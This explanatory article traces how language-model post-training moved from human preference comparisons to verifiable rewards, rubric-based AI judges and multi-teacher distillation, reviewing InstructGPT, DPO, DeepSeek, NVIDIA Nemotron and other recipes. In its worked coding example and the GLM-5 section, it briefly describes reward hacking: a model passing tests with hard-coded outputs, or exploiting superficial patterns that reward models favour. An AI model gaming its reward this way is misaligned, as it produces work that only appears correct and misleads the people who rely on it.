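# The declining share of human preference data in the training of language models, 2022 to 2026

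## How language models are rewarded after pretraining

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast collection of documents, most of them from the web. The model gains knowledge this way, but it does not learn to answer questions reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if continuing a quiz.

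Around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, developers turned pretrained models into assistants mainly with human preference data, meaning records of people choosing which of two or more answers they prefer, or rating answers to show their preferences. By 2026, much post-training used other sources of reward, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, a suite of tests that runs a piece of code, or another AI model that marks answers against a written list of criteria. But developers still used human preferences, and Lambert writes in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that models trained heavily on checkable problems "still utilize large amounts of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). How far the share of preference data has fallen depends on how the rewards work and on how one defines the share.

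### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI published the standard early method a few months before it released ChatGPT. At the release, it said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with small changes to data collection. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a pretrained model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They hired about 40 contractors and produced a family of models called InstructGPT in three steps.

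In the first step, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but the text now consists of requests followed by good replies.

A contractor next ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Four ranked answers yield six pairwise comparisons and nine yield 36, so the 33,207 training prompts in this step gave roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a smaller network of 6 billion parameters that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number used in place of the contractors' judgment.

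The last step was reinforcement learning. The model wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds over 31,144 customer prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times. It also mixed pretraining text into this step, because scores on some public language benchmarks had dropped without it.

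During the reinforcement learning, the reward model, already trained on human judgments, scored a quarter of a million new answers without anyone reviewing them. This makes reward models economical, but it also makes their errors matter, because the model in training is pushed towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when a contractor would judge the answer differently.

The contractors were also unrepresentative of people in general. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, which during training put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

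### From comparisons to a score

A ranking has no units. To get a number out of it, OpenAI and most of its successors used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics that assumes every answer has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people choose one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the gap is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that people choose A 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

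Training the reward model runs this calculation backwards. The developers know which answer the person chose and want scores that make the choice unsurprising, so they minimise

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores A one point above B and the contractor also chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores are corrected by a larger amount. Over many thousands of pairs, the network learns, imperfectly, whatever features of an answer go along with being chosen. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The contractors disagreed with each other often enough that the models could not have done much better.

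With a score in hand, RLHF trains the model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, in this case the one produced by the imitation step. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one. OpenAI set β to 0.02. For example, an answer might have a reward of 2.0 and now be about 22,000 (e^10) times as probable as it was at the start. Ratios this large are ordinary, because the probability of any one long answer is minute. The penalty is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, which leaves 1.8. An answer with a reward of 2.5 but a logarithm of 40 has a penalty of 0.8, which leaves 1.7. The first answer therefore ends up with the higher total, although the reward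 model scored it lower.

The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those people compared, because the reward model is accurate only for such answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that the penalty also keeps answers varied. Without it, the model could learn to give only a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which optimizes the RLHF objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The updates are largest for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly.

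DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it also needs comparisons of answers. Both are ways of running a preference stage, a stage of post-training whose reward or loss comes from such comparisons, whether people or AI models made them. Developers sometimes use the name RLHF loosely for training on comparisons that an AI model labelled.

### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks don't require people to judge which answer is better. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training report from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. Researchers had already trained models on feedback about correctness before the method had this name.

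In Lambert's example, the model has to add all the prime numbers below 20. It writes out its working and puts its final answer in a marked box. A short program extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the answer against unit tests, which check that a function returns the right output for a given input. Many developers give a reward of 1 only when every test passes, while others give partial credit in proportion to the tests passed.

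Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was nearly called "RL with ground truth rewards". Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, explains that the team dropped that name because a verifiable task doesn't always have a single correct answer. For example, many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers, and one set of tests can accept them all.

In each round of training, the model generates several answers to each question, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards those that passed. This can repeat the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas training by imitation usually makes one or two passes. For tasks that take many actions, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, developers build an environment, which consists of a set of tasks, the tools to attempt them, and a grader that returns a reward.

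*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but are hard to inspect, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a developer who can check correctness must still decide whether to reward style, consistency or length as well, and how much. A correct proof, for example, can be long or short, clear or barely readable.

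### Rubrics, AI judges and generative reward models

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key. One response is to break "a good answer" into a list of smaller questions. A rubric reward comes from having an AI judge (a language model that grades or compares answers) mark an answer against written criteria, and then adding up the marks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it for a single prompt as

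reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each mark m is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, and each weight w sets how much the criterion counts. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the list. With one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program as the marker, the formula is a verifiable reward, so the paper treats RLVR as a special case of the rubric. Other versions allow negative weights for faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which an answer earns the weight of a fault by avoiding it.

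AI judges can also work without a rubric. A developer shows the judge a request and two answers and asks which is better, much as OpenAI asked its contractors. The developer can also ask for a score out of ten. The judge may be an ordinary chat model given instructions but no special training.

A generative reward model is a language model trained specifically to judge answers. The reward model in InstructGPT returns only a number, while a generative one typically writes out its reasoning and then gives a score or names the better answer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes several ways to train one. In one of them, the model writes many lines of reasoning about a pair of answers and is trained on those that end in the correct verdict. A verdict is correct if it matches the recorded preference, which comes from humans according to *GRAM-R²* (2025).

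*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers at first only prompted language-model judges, then trained them by imitation and DPO, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This last method checks the judge's verdicts against reference labels, which can come from human comparisons. A training report could therefore truthfully list a run under "verifiable rewards" even if its entire signal came from human preferences, which makes human preference data harder to count.

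### One request, scored three ways

Someone learning to program might tell a language model that they are nervous about it and ask for a Python function, with an explanation, that averages a list of numbers and returns 0 if the list is empty.

Answer A has a correct function and one line of comment: "Arithmetic mean, with a guard clause for the empty iterable." Answer B begins with a remark that most beginners struggle with this, then explains the code line by line in everyday words. Its function crashes when given an empty list.

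In a hypothetical example, seven out of ten raters choose B, and the developer has written three unit tests, one of which uses an empty list. A rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to code that passes its tests, 0.7 to an explanation that covers each step in plain words, and 0.3 to a tone that is reassuring without talking down.

| Method | Answer A | Answer B | What can move the score | What cannot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
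| Human comparison | Chosen by 3 in 10 | Chosen by 7 in 10 | Anything a rater notices | A bug that no rater notices |
| Unit tests, all or nothing | 1 | 0 | Output on the three tested inputs | The explanation, the tone, any other input |
| Rubric | 0.5 | 0.5 | The three listed criteria | Whatever nobody listed |

Human raters chose B seven times in ten, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a score gap of about 0.85. Training would push the model towards patient explanations, which this person probably needed, but also slightly towards code that crashes. Some raters who chose B may have missed the bug, while others may have seen it and valued the explanation more. The data contains only their choices, so these two cases look the same.

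A outscores B on the tests by the widest possible margin, though B would get two thirds with partial credit. The tests catch the bug every time and take almost no compute to run. But an answer with the same function would also get 1 if it gave no explanation or called the question stupid. A function that returned the three expected outputs without calculating any averages would get 1 too. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers of the reward did not intend.

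The two answers tie on the rubric. A earns 1.0 of the 2.0 available points for its code, and B earns 0.7 for its explanation and 0.3 for its tone. If the weight on tone rises from 0.3 to 0.7, B leads with 0.58 of the available points to A's 0.42. A rubric combines the code and the explanation into one score and lets anyone see why an answer got that score, but somebody has to decide how much kindness to a beginner counts relative to working code. The rubric's author makes that decision once, in advance, for every answer to the prompt, whereas each rater in a human comparison makes it silently.

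Developers can combine these methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes rubrics in which a program checks some criteria and an AI judge marks the "fuzzy" ones. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that the sharp distinction between RLHF and RLVR is a simplification for teaching and is rare in current training.

### Four meanings of "share"

If training mixes different kinds of reward, "the share of human preference data" can refer to several quantities, and the evidence on it covers at least four.

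The share of computing that goes into preference stages depends heavily on whether pretraining is counted. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for imitation and 60 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on their largest model, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.) RLHF thus took 92% of the computing in the two post-training runs, but under 2% of the total including pretraining.

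The share of training prompts that counts as preference data depends on which prompts are included. InstructGPT's three training steps used about 77,000 prompts in total, and people compared answers for 43% of them. Adding the prompts whose answers only the reward model scored brings the share to 83%.

Preference data's share of spending is the portion of developers' data budgets that pays people to compare answers, rather than to write tests and rubrics or build environments. This share can fall even if spending on human judgment does not, for example when a company moves its contractors from comparing answers to writing rubrics.

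The share of influence on behaviour is how much of the finished model's behaviour, as users see it, comes from training on preferences. It is the hardest share to measure because it requires training the model with and without the preference stage, and the result depends on which behaviour is examined. The influences of different stages also don't add up to 100%. If a good answer needs both correct code and a readable explanation, and a different stage teaches each, removing either stage may spoil the answer.

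InstructGPT already showed that training after pretraining can greatly influence a model's answers with relatively little computing. Contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Imitating example answers accounts for part of that gain, but contractors rated the models higher again after reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favors InstructGPT because it was trained to please people like these contractors, but contractors who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate.

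An invented laboratory makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Over two years it expands everything, but it expands its training on checkable tasks most.

| Preference stages in an invented laboratory | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing | 80 of 100 units (80%) | 160 of 2,000 units (8%) |
| Training prompts | 100,000 of 200,000 (50%) | 200,000 of 400,000 (50%) |
| Money spent on data | $4 million of $5 million (80%) | $6 million of $20 million (30%) |
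| Influence: how often users prefer everyday advice from the full model to advice from one trained without the stage | 70% | 70% |

Human preference data's share of computing has fallen by a factor of ten, while its share of prompts has not changed. This can happen because each prompt counts once, however much computing it uses. A model might write a few one-page answers to a chat request, but make dozens of attempts at a hard mathematics problem, each thousands of tokens long, and then repeat the problem the next day. Preference data's influence on everyday advice has not changed either, because the extra mathematics training did not replace it in shaping how advice sounds.

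In every row that counts a quantity, the laboratory uses more preference data or preference training than before, with twice the computing, twice the prompts and 50% more money. Someone who read only the first row could accurately report that preference training's share had fallen from 80% to 8%, even though the contractors comparing answers had more work.

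## What published training reports say about reward sources

Many developers publish a technical report when they release a model. The most detailed reports come from organisations whose models anyone can download, including NVIDIA, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Xiaomi and Z.ai. These reports usually list the stages of post-training in order and describe the reward used in each, so a reader can check each stage for preference data. The share of training that relies on preference data is harder to work out, because developers seldom publish how many prompts or how much computing they used for each kind of reward.

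### Llama 3, Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known open recipes of 2023 and 2024 used the same components as InstructGPT in a different arrangement. Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, former colleagues at the Allen Institute, review the changes in a 2026 Interconnects podcast with written notes, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. For Llama 3, released in July 2024, Meta repeated one procedure six times. In each round, it trained a reward model, had the language model write several answers to every prompt, and trained the language model to imitate the answers with the best scores. A step of DPO followed.

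Meta did not run reinforcement learning against the reward model's score, so Llama 3 was not trained with RLHF in the strict sense. Its training still depended on human comparisons, which Meta used to train the reward model that filtered responses and to supply the pairs for DPO.

*Tulu 3*, published in November 2024, describes three training stages: imitation, DPO and RLVR. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the Allen Institute used about 270,000 preference pairs in DPO and about 30,000 prompts with verifiable rewards in RLVR. OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than people, rated the answers in those pairs, and the institute paired higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones.

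DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, gave checkable rewards the main part. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with programs that checked its final answers and their format. R1 itself then went through four stages:

1. Imitation of a small set of worked solutions.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with rewards from programs.
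3. Imitation again, this time of good solutions that the model had written after stage 2, along with examples of ordinary writing and question answering.
4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Programs still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

Stage 4 is therefore partly a preference stage. According to the version of the R1 report that *Nature* published in 2025, the comparisons came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to cancel any bias towards the answer shown first. DeepSeek averaged the verdicts, dropped the pairs without a clear winner, and trained the helpfulness reward model on the remaining 66,000.

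Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes at about this point and that developers moved preferences into the reward used in reinforcement learning, for example through a reward model. A recipe without DPO can therefore contain as much preference data as one with it.

Lambert guesses that DPO became less useful as developers generated more of their imitation data with their own models. The Allen Institute trains its models to imitate answers from other developers' models, which differ a good deal from what its own pretrained model would write. Lambert thinks this leaves small flaws that DPO corrects, and that a developer using more of its own model's answers has fewer flaws to correct.

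### The recipes of late 2025 and 2026

Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's reasoning model from late 2025, kept the three training stages of Tülu 3. For each preference pair, the institute took one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model of the same family and labeled the larger model's answer as preferred, so neither a person nor an AI judge had to compare them.

Other developers combine several kinds of reward in one stage. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with rubric scores that the model gives its own answers. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning with increasingly mixed rewards. The reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that need a tool, and a judge model or another grader passes or fails each answer. The agentic stage, for tasks that take many actions, uses more than 10,000 checkable software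 engineering and command-line tasks, as well as difficult web searches.

The third stage of GLM-5 is "general" reinforcement learning. Z.ai wanted answers that were free of errors, showed "emotional intelligence", and were of high quality in particular tasks such as translation and role-play. The reward combines fixed rules, reward models that return a score, and generative reward models. Z.ai combines them because each has weaknesses. Rules are precise but cover little. Scoring models make training efficient, but the language model learns to exploit superficial patterns that they reward. Generative reward models are less prone to this, but their judgments vary more.

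Z.ai also had experts write answers for the general stage, because models trained only on model-written text drift towards a wordy, formulaic style. Outside annotation companies helped build the mathematics and science problems. The report documents paid human work in these two places, and neither involved comparing answers. Z.ai describes the reward models but does not say who labelled their training data.

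*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes the strongest claim to have reduced human feedback. It reports that DeepSeek dropped reward models that return a single number because they need extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to verify, the company prepared rubrics and had a generative reward model grade the answers. The model being trained is also the grader, so reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judgments together.

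According to DeepSeek, this required "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The company does not say how many annotations it used, or whether the annotators compared answers, scored them or wrote criteria. The statement is good evidence that DeepSeek relies less on human annotation than it once did, but it cannot be turned into a percentage.

Xiaomi trained about six specialist models and merged them into MiMo-V2-Flash. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists, had one model imitate their written solutions, and finished with another run of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA gives the fullest descriptions of preference data in three 2026 reports: *Nemotron 3 Super*, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

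| Model | Stages of post-training | Sources of reward | Human judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 | Imitation; DPO; RLVR | Pairs from a larger and a smaller model; checks | None in the making of the pairs |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Imitation; about six specialists; merging | Different rewards for domains such as mathematics, search and safety | Unclear from Interconnects |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Three specialists; imitation of their solutions; final reinforcement learning | Rewards for domains such as science and mathematics | Unclear from Interconnects |
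| *GLM-5* | Imitation; reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning; distillation | Tests and AI judges; then rules and two kinds of reward model | Experts wrote answers; source of reward-model labels not given |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialists; merging | Rules and tests; rubrics with a generative reward model | A "minimal" set of annotations of unspecified kind |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Imitation; "verifiable" reinforcement learning; software tasks; RLHF | Checks, rubrics and a generative reward model; tests; the reward model again | People compared answers for the reward model |
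| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Imitation; "verifiable" reinforcement learning; more than ten specialists; merging in two rounds | Checks and AI judges; a generative reward model for chat | RLHF for the chat specialist; source of labels not given |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Super model) | Imitation; joint RLVR and RLHF; specialists; merging in two stages | Checks, AI judges and a generative reward model | "Newly collected preference data"; source of labels not given |

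Every NVIDIA recipe in the table explicitly includes RLHF. Only the Nemotron 3 Super report also identifies datasets used to train the reward model and makes clear that people made the comparisons.

### Human comparisons inside a "verifiable" stage

NVIDIA divides the reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Super into three main stages. Judging by their titles, preferences enter only in the last.

In Stage 1, called "Multi-environment RL from Verifiable Rewards", NVIDIA trained the model on 21 environments and 37 datasets at once, because training on a single environment made it much worse at other tasks. The environments cover mathematics, code, science, long documents, puzzles and tool use, as well as safety, chat and instruction following.

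Some rewards in this stage are less strict than a test suite. For one set of complex instructions, NVIDIA calculates the reward from a rubric written in advance. For tasks with many steps, such as searching the web, it takes a recorded solution by an expert model, picks a step where the model in training is unsure what to do next, and rewards that model for an action similar to the expert's.

In Stage 2, the model receives a real code repository with a reported fault and writes a patch, which earns a reward only if it passes the tests.

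Stage 3 is RLHF. NVIDIA built a generative reward model on Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on three collections of comparisons. The first was HelpSteer3, which has 40,500 labelled examples according to *RRC* (2026), a paper on generative reward models. The second was the commercially usable portion of about 140,000 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The third was human preference data that NVIDIA describes only as more recently collected.

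The reward model also follows written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide Nemotron 3 Super on topics such as safety and its own identity. A single judgment can therefore depend on both the preferences of thousands of people and a principle written by an employee.

NVIDIA says in its description of stage 3 that it also used this reward model throughout stage 1, a change from how it trained the smaller predecessor, Nemotron 3 Nano. Neither the title of stage 1 nor the description of its data indicates this. The data description lists mathematics, code, science, safety and several other subjects, but not chat.

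Two of the three stages used preference rewards, although only one has a title that suggests it. The other is stage 1, which NVIDIA calls its primary training stage. NVIDIA does not say how many stage 1 prompts went to the reward model, so the share of preference rewards in that stage is unknown and might have been small.

NVIDIA's later reports also use the term RLVR for training that includes RLHF. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a specialist for following instructions and avoiding factual errors. NVIDIA describes the specialist's training as "domain-focused RLVR", but lists RLHF environments among its ingredients, included to stop the model from overfitting to the other tasks and to keep its answers helpful.

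Preferences also influenced Ultra's training before any reinforcement learning. To make chat examples for the imitation stage, NVIDIA had GLM-5 write several answers to each prompt, and a generative reward model picked the best one. Meta had used a reward model in much the same way for Llama 3. A table of reinforcement learning rewards would omit this use of preferences, because the model being trained only imitates the chosen answer.

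NVIDIA trained Ultra's reward model with what it calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It rewarded the reward model for accurately predicting the scores and ranking of two answers, so here too "verifiable" can include recorded preferences.

NVIDIA states that it ran RLVR and RLHF together when training Nemotron 3.5 Super. A program or a reward model scored each answer, depending on the environment it came from. The recipe overview still calls this stage "RLVR", and later passages call the resulting model the "text-RLVR checkpoint". NVIDIA also lists RLVR as the only reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a smaller model. Because the company used the same term for a stage that included RLHF, Lightning may also have learned from preferences.

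Stage names can also suggest more human preference data than a recipe uses. Olmo 3 has a DPO stage, but its preferred answers are those of the larger of two models, not ones chosen by people. Stage names describe the training method fairly well, but they are a poor guide to whether a person made the judgment behind the reward. For NVIDIA's models, counting "RLHF" stages underestimates the amount of preference data.

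### When many specialists become one model

By 2026, several developers were training a group of specialist models and merging them into one. Interconnects credits Xiaomi with the first clear version of this method, now called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. DeepSeek and NVIDIA then used it with more than ten specialists each.

NVIDIA adopted it because its single "verifiable" stage had grown to include so many environments that each subject supplied only a few examples to any one round of training. Lambert adds that the approach lets separate teams work on separate specialists at the same time.

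The specialists act as teachers, and the final model is the student. The student writes an answer to a prompt, say a request for advice. The teacher responsible for that kind of prompt reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. For every token, the training signal is

signal = ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose the student begins its advice with a word it gave a probability of 0.3. If the teacher's probability for that word is 0.6, the signal is ln 2, or about +0.69, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.03, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. The signal is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

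In distillation, the student model learns only to match its teacher's probabilities. No program checks its answers, and no reward model scores them. If people's comparisons shaped the teacher, they still affect the student through those probabilities, even though this stage uses no comparisons.

NVIDIA trained one of the teacher models for Nemotron 3.5 Super, the "alignment teacher", mainly by RLHF to be good at chat and to match human preferences. A generative reward model compared each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and NVIDIA averaged the scores on separate criteria. The training also included some practice in declining to answer when unsure.

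NVIDIA did the merging in two stages. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage, alongside teachers for agentic tasks, reasoning and the use of tools on images. It handled 30% in the second stage, which was larger and aimed at chat quality and vision. Based on the batch sizes and lengths of the two stages, the alignment teacher handled about 27% of some 56,000 prompts overall.

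That 27% is one of three defensible answers to the question of how much of the merging depends on preference data:

| What one counts | Share of the merging that depends on preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts whose training signal comes directly from comparisons | 0% |
| Prompts that went to the alignment teacher | About 27% |
| Prompts handled by any model with preference training in its history | Nearly all |

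The 0% follows from the definition of a preference stage, since the loss compares probabilities, not answers. The last row reflects the teachers' earlier training, because nearly all of them, and the student, started as copies of the model that had already been through joint RLVR and RLHF. A mathematics prompt therefore went to a teacher with some preference training, although that training probably had little to do with how it solves equations.

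The share of prompts in the middle row doesn't measure influence, because student models learn more from some teachers than from others. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA measured how much of the gap between the student and each specialist teacher the merging closed. It closed 17% of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 88% on a test of software repair. On Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations with complicated instructions, the student finished slightly ahead of its teacher.

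NVIDIA thinks the method works best when the student already sometimes produces the kind of answer its teacher favours. A change of tone might therefore transfer more easily than a new way of solving problems. If so, preference training would have more influence than its share of prompts suggests. This is only a plausible extension of NVIDIA's explanation, and none of the tests in that comparison measures which answers people like.

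DeepSeek's report on V4 does not give enough information for even the middle calculation. Its formula weights each specialist, usually by importance, but the description of the method does not list the weights. Z.ai ends GLM-5's training by distilling from the model's own earlier stages, and writes that it mixed the prompts from those stages "in appropriate proportions".

Preferences can also pass from one company's model to another's. GLM-5 learned its style partly from answers by human experts and partly from reward models, and NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to imitate GLM-5's chat answers. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA took its mathematics and science solutions from Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) and its new chat examples from Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models. Some of the human judgment behind those models probably influences NVIDIA's models, but a count of NVIDIA's own preference data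 would not include it.

### How Lambert and Timbers read the record

Lambert writes on Interconnects that developers have moved on from almost every part of the InstructGPT recipe. They use few human-written demonstrations, and although they still have reward models, these are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert is more tentative about comparisons, writing that there is "likely some human preference data still in the loop" but that synthetic data probably plays a much bigger role.

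The reports mostly support this. DeepSeek, the Allen Institute and Z.ai all describe training in which programs, rubrics or other models supply much of the reward. NVIDIA is a partial exception, since it gathered new human comparisons and also began using its reward model at an earlier stage. One company's practice cannot show what is typical, though, and NVIDIA may stand out partly because it describes its preference data more fully than the others do.

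NVIDIA reported large gains from the RLHF stage of Nemotron 3 Super at a time when such stages had fallen out of favour elsewhere. Timbers therefore suspects that some of the changes in training recipes followed "what's in fashion" rather than a rigorous set of experiments. If so, the disappearance of preference stages from published recipes is weak evidence that they stopped being useful, since some developers may have dropped them because DeepSeek did.

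Reports also cover only what developers chose to describe. Lambert points out that GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, appear to have simpler recipes than their competitors, and their reports discuss specialists less, but the actual procedures may be more alike than the write-ups. A team that considers its reward model routine may give it one sentence, as NVIDIA did for the reward model it used in stage 1. A developer may likewise have used human comparisons even if its report never mentions them.

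The largest gap in published reports is for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed. In 2022, OpenAI described each step of InstructGPT's training, including the number of prompts used. No comparably detailed account exists for the leading closed models of 2026. Lambert, who has tried to get laboratories to share more, says that how they divide their compute is among the hardest things to learn, because disclosing it would reveal where they expect progress and where they feel weak.

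Open recipes may not reflect how closed models are trained. Lambert's notes describe the closed recipes of 2024 as having many stages of RLHF, while open recipes were settling on a single step of DPO. Developers of open models can also save on human comparisons by imitating models whose makers have already paid for them. A company with the strongest model has less to gain from imitation and may have to collect more comparisons itself.

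## How much computing and money go to each kind of reward

Training reports usually name the rewards a developer used but not how much computing or money went to each. A few give GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour) or counts of training steps, which allow rough estimates. These estimates are strong evidence that reinforcement learning has grown relative to pretraining, but much weaker evidence of how it is divided between preferences and checkable tasks, because most developers publish one total for both.

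### Post-training compared with pretraining

The clearest comparison comes from DeepSeek, which released two models a few weeks apart, both trained from the same pretrained base. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours used for the first model, V3: 2,664,000 for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching it to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which is about 0.2% of the pretraining figure. The full computing used for post-training was probably larger, since V3 also learned from the reasoning of early R1 models, and the 5,000 hours do not appear to include training those models.

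*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 147,000 GPU-hours for R1. The experimental R1-Zero took 101,000 (512 GPUs for about 198 hours), R1 itself took 41,000 (the same GPUs for about 80 hours), and creating data for the imitation stages took 5,000. The total is 5.5% of the GPU-hours used for V3's pretraining and 29 times what DeepSeek had reported for V3's post-training. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000. This excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model and all wages, including those of the annotators who checked some of the training examples.

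By December 2025, post-training spending had risen again relative to pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, and argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. It doesn't give a figure in GPU-hours, but if pretraining took about as many GPU-hours as V3's, 10% would be about 266,000.

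The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) improved one of its models by training it for longer. After releasing Olmo 3, it resumed the reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours. An unofficial online summary, also titled *Olmo 3*, puts the original project at about 47 days of pretraining and 9 days of post-training on 1,024 GPUs. If those figures are right, post-training originally used 19% as much GPU time as pretraining, and the extension raised that to about 29%.

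Only outside estimates exist for most other companies. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending around 5% of its pretraining compute on post-training, and that Google spent "likely under 5%" on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. They also write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training therefore drove 18 months of improvement. In July 2025, xAI said it ran the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

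| Model | Post-training as a share of pretraining | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 1.8% | OpenAI's figures |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | DeepSeek's figures |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 5.5% | DeepSeek's figures, including R1-Zero |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Under 5% | Outside estimate |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | About 19% | Unofficial summary |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Over 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
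| Qwen models (January 2026) | About 5% | Outside estimate |

The rows measure different things, so small gaps between them mean little. The large rise at DeepSeek is reliable because the same company measured V3 and R1 in the same units. But every percentage in the table covers all of post-training, so a company could double its figure by training on more mathematics, more preference data, or both.

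### Preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek disclosed how long it used preference rewards, which most developers don't. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400, or 24% of the stage, when it also added general requests such as writing tasks.

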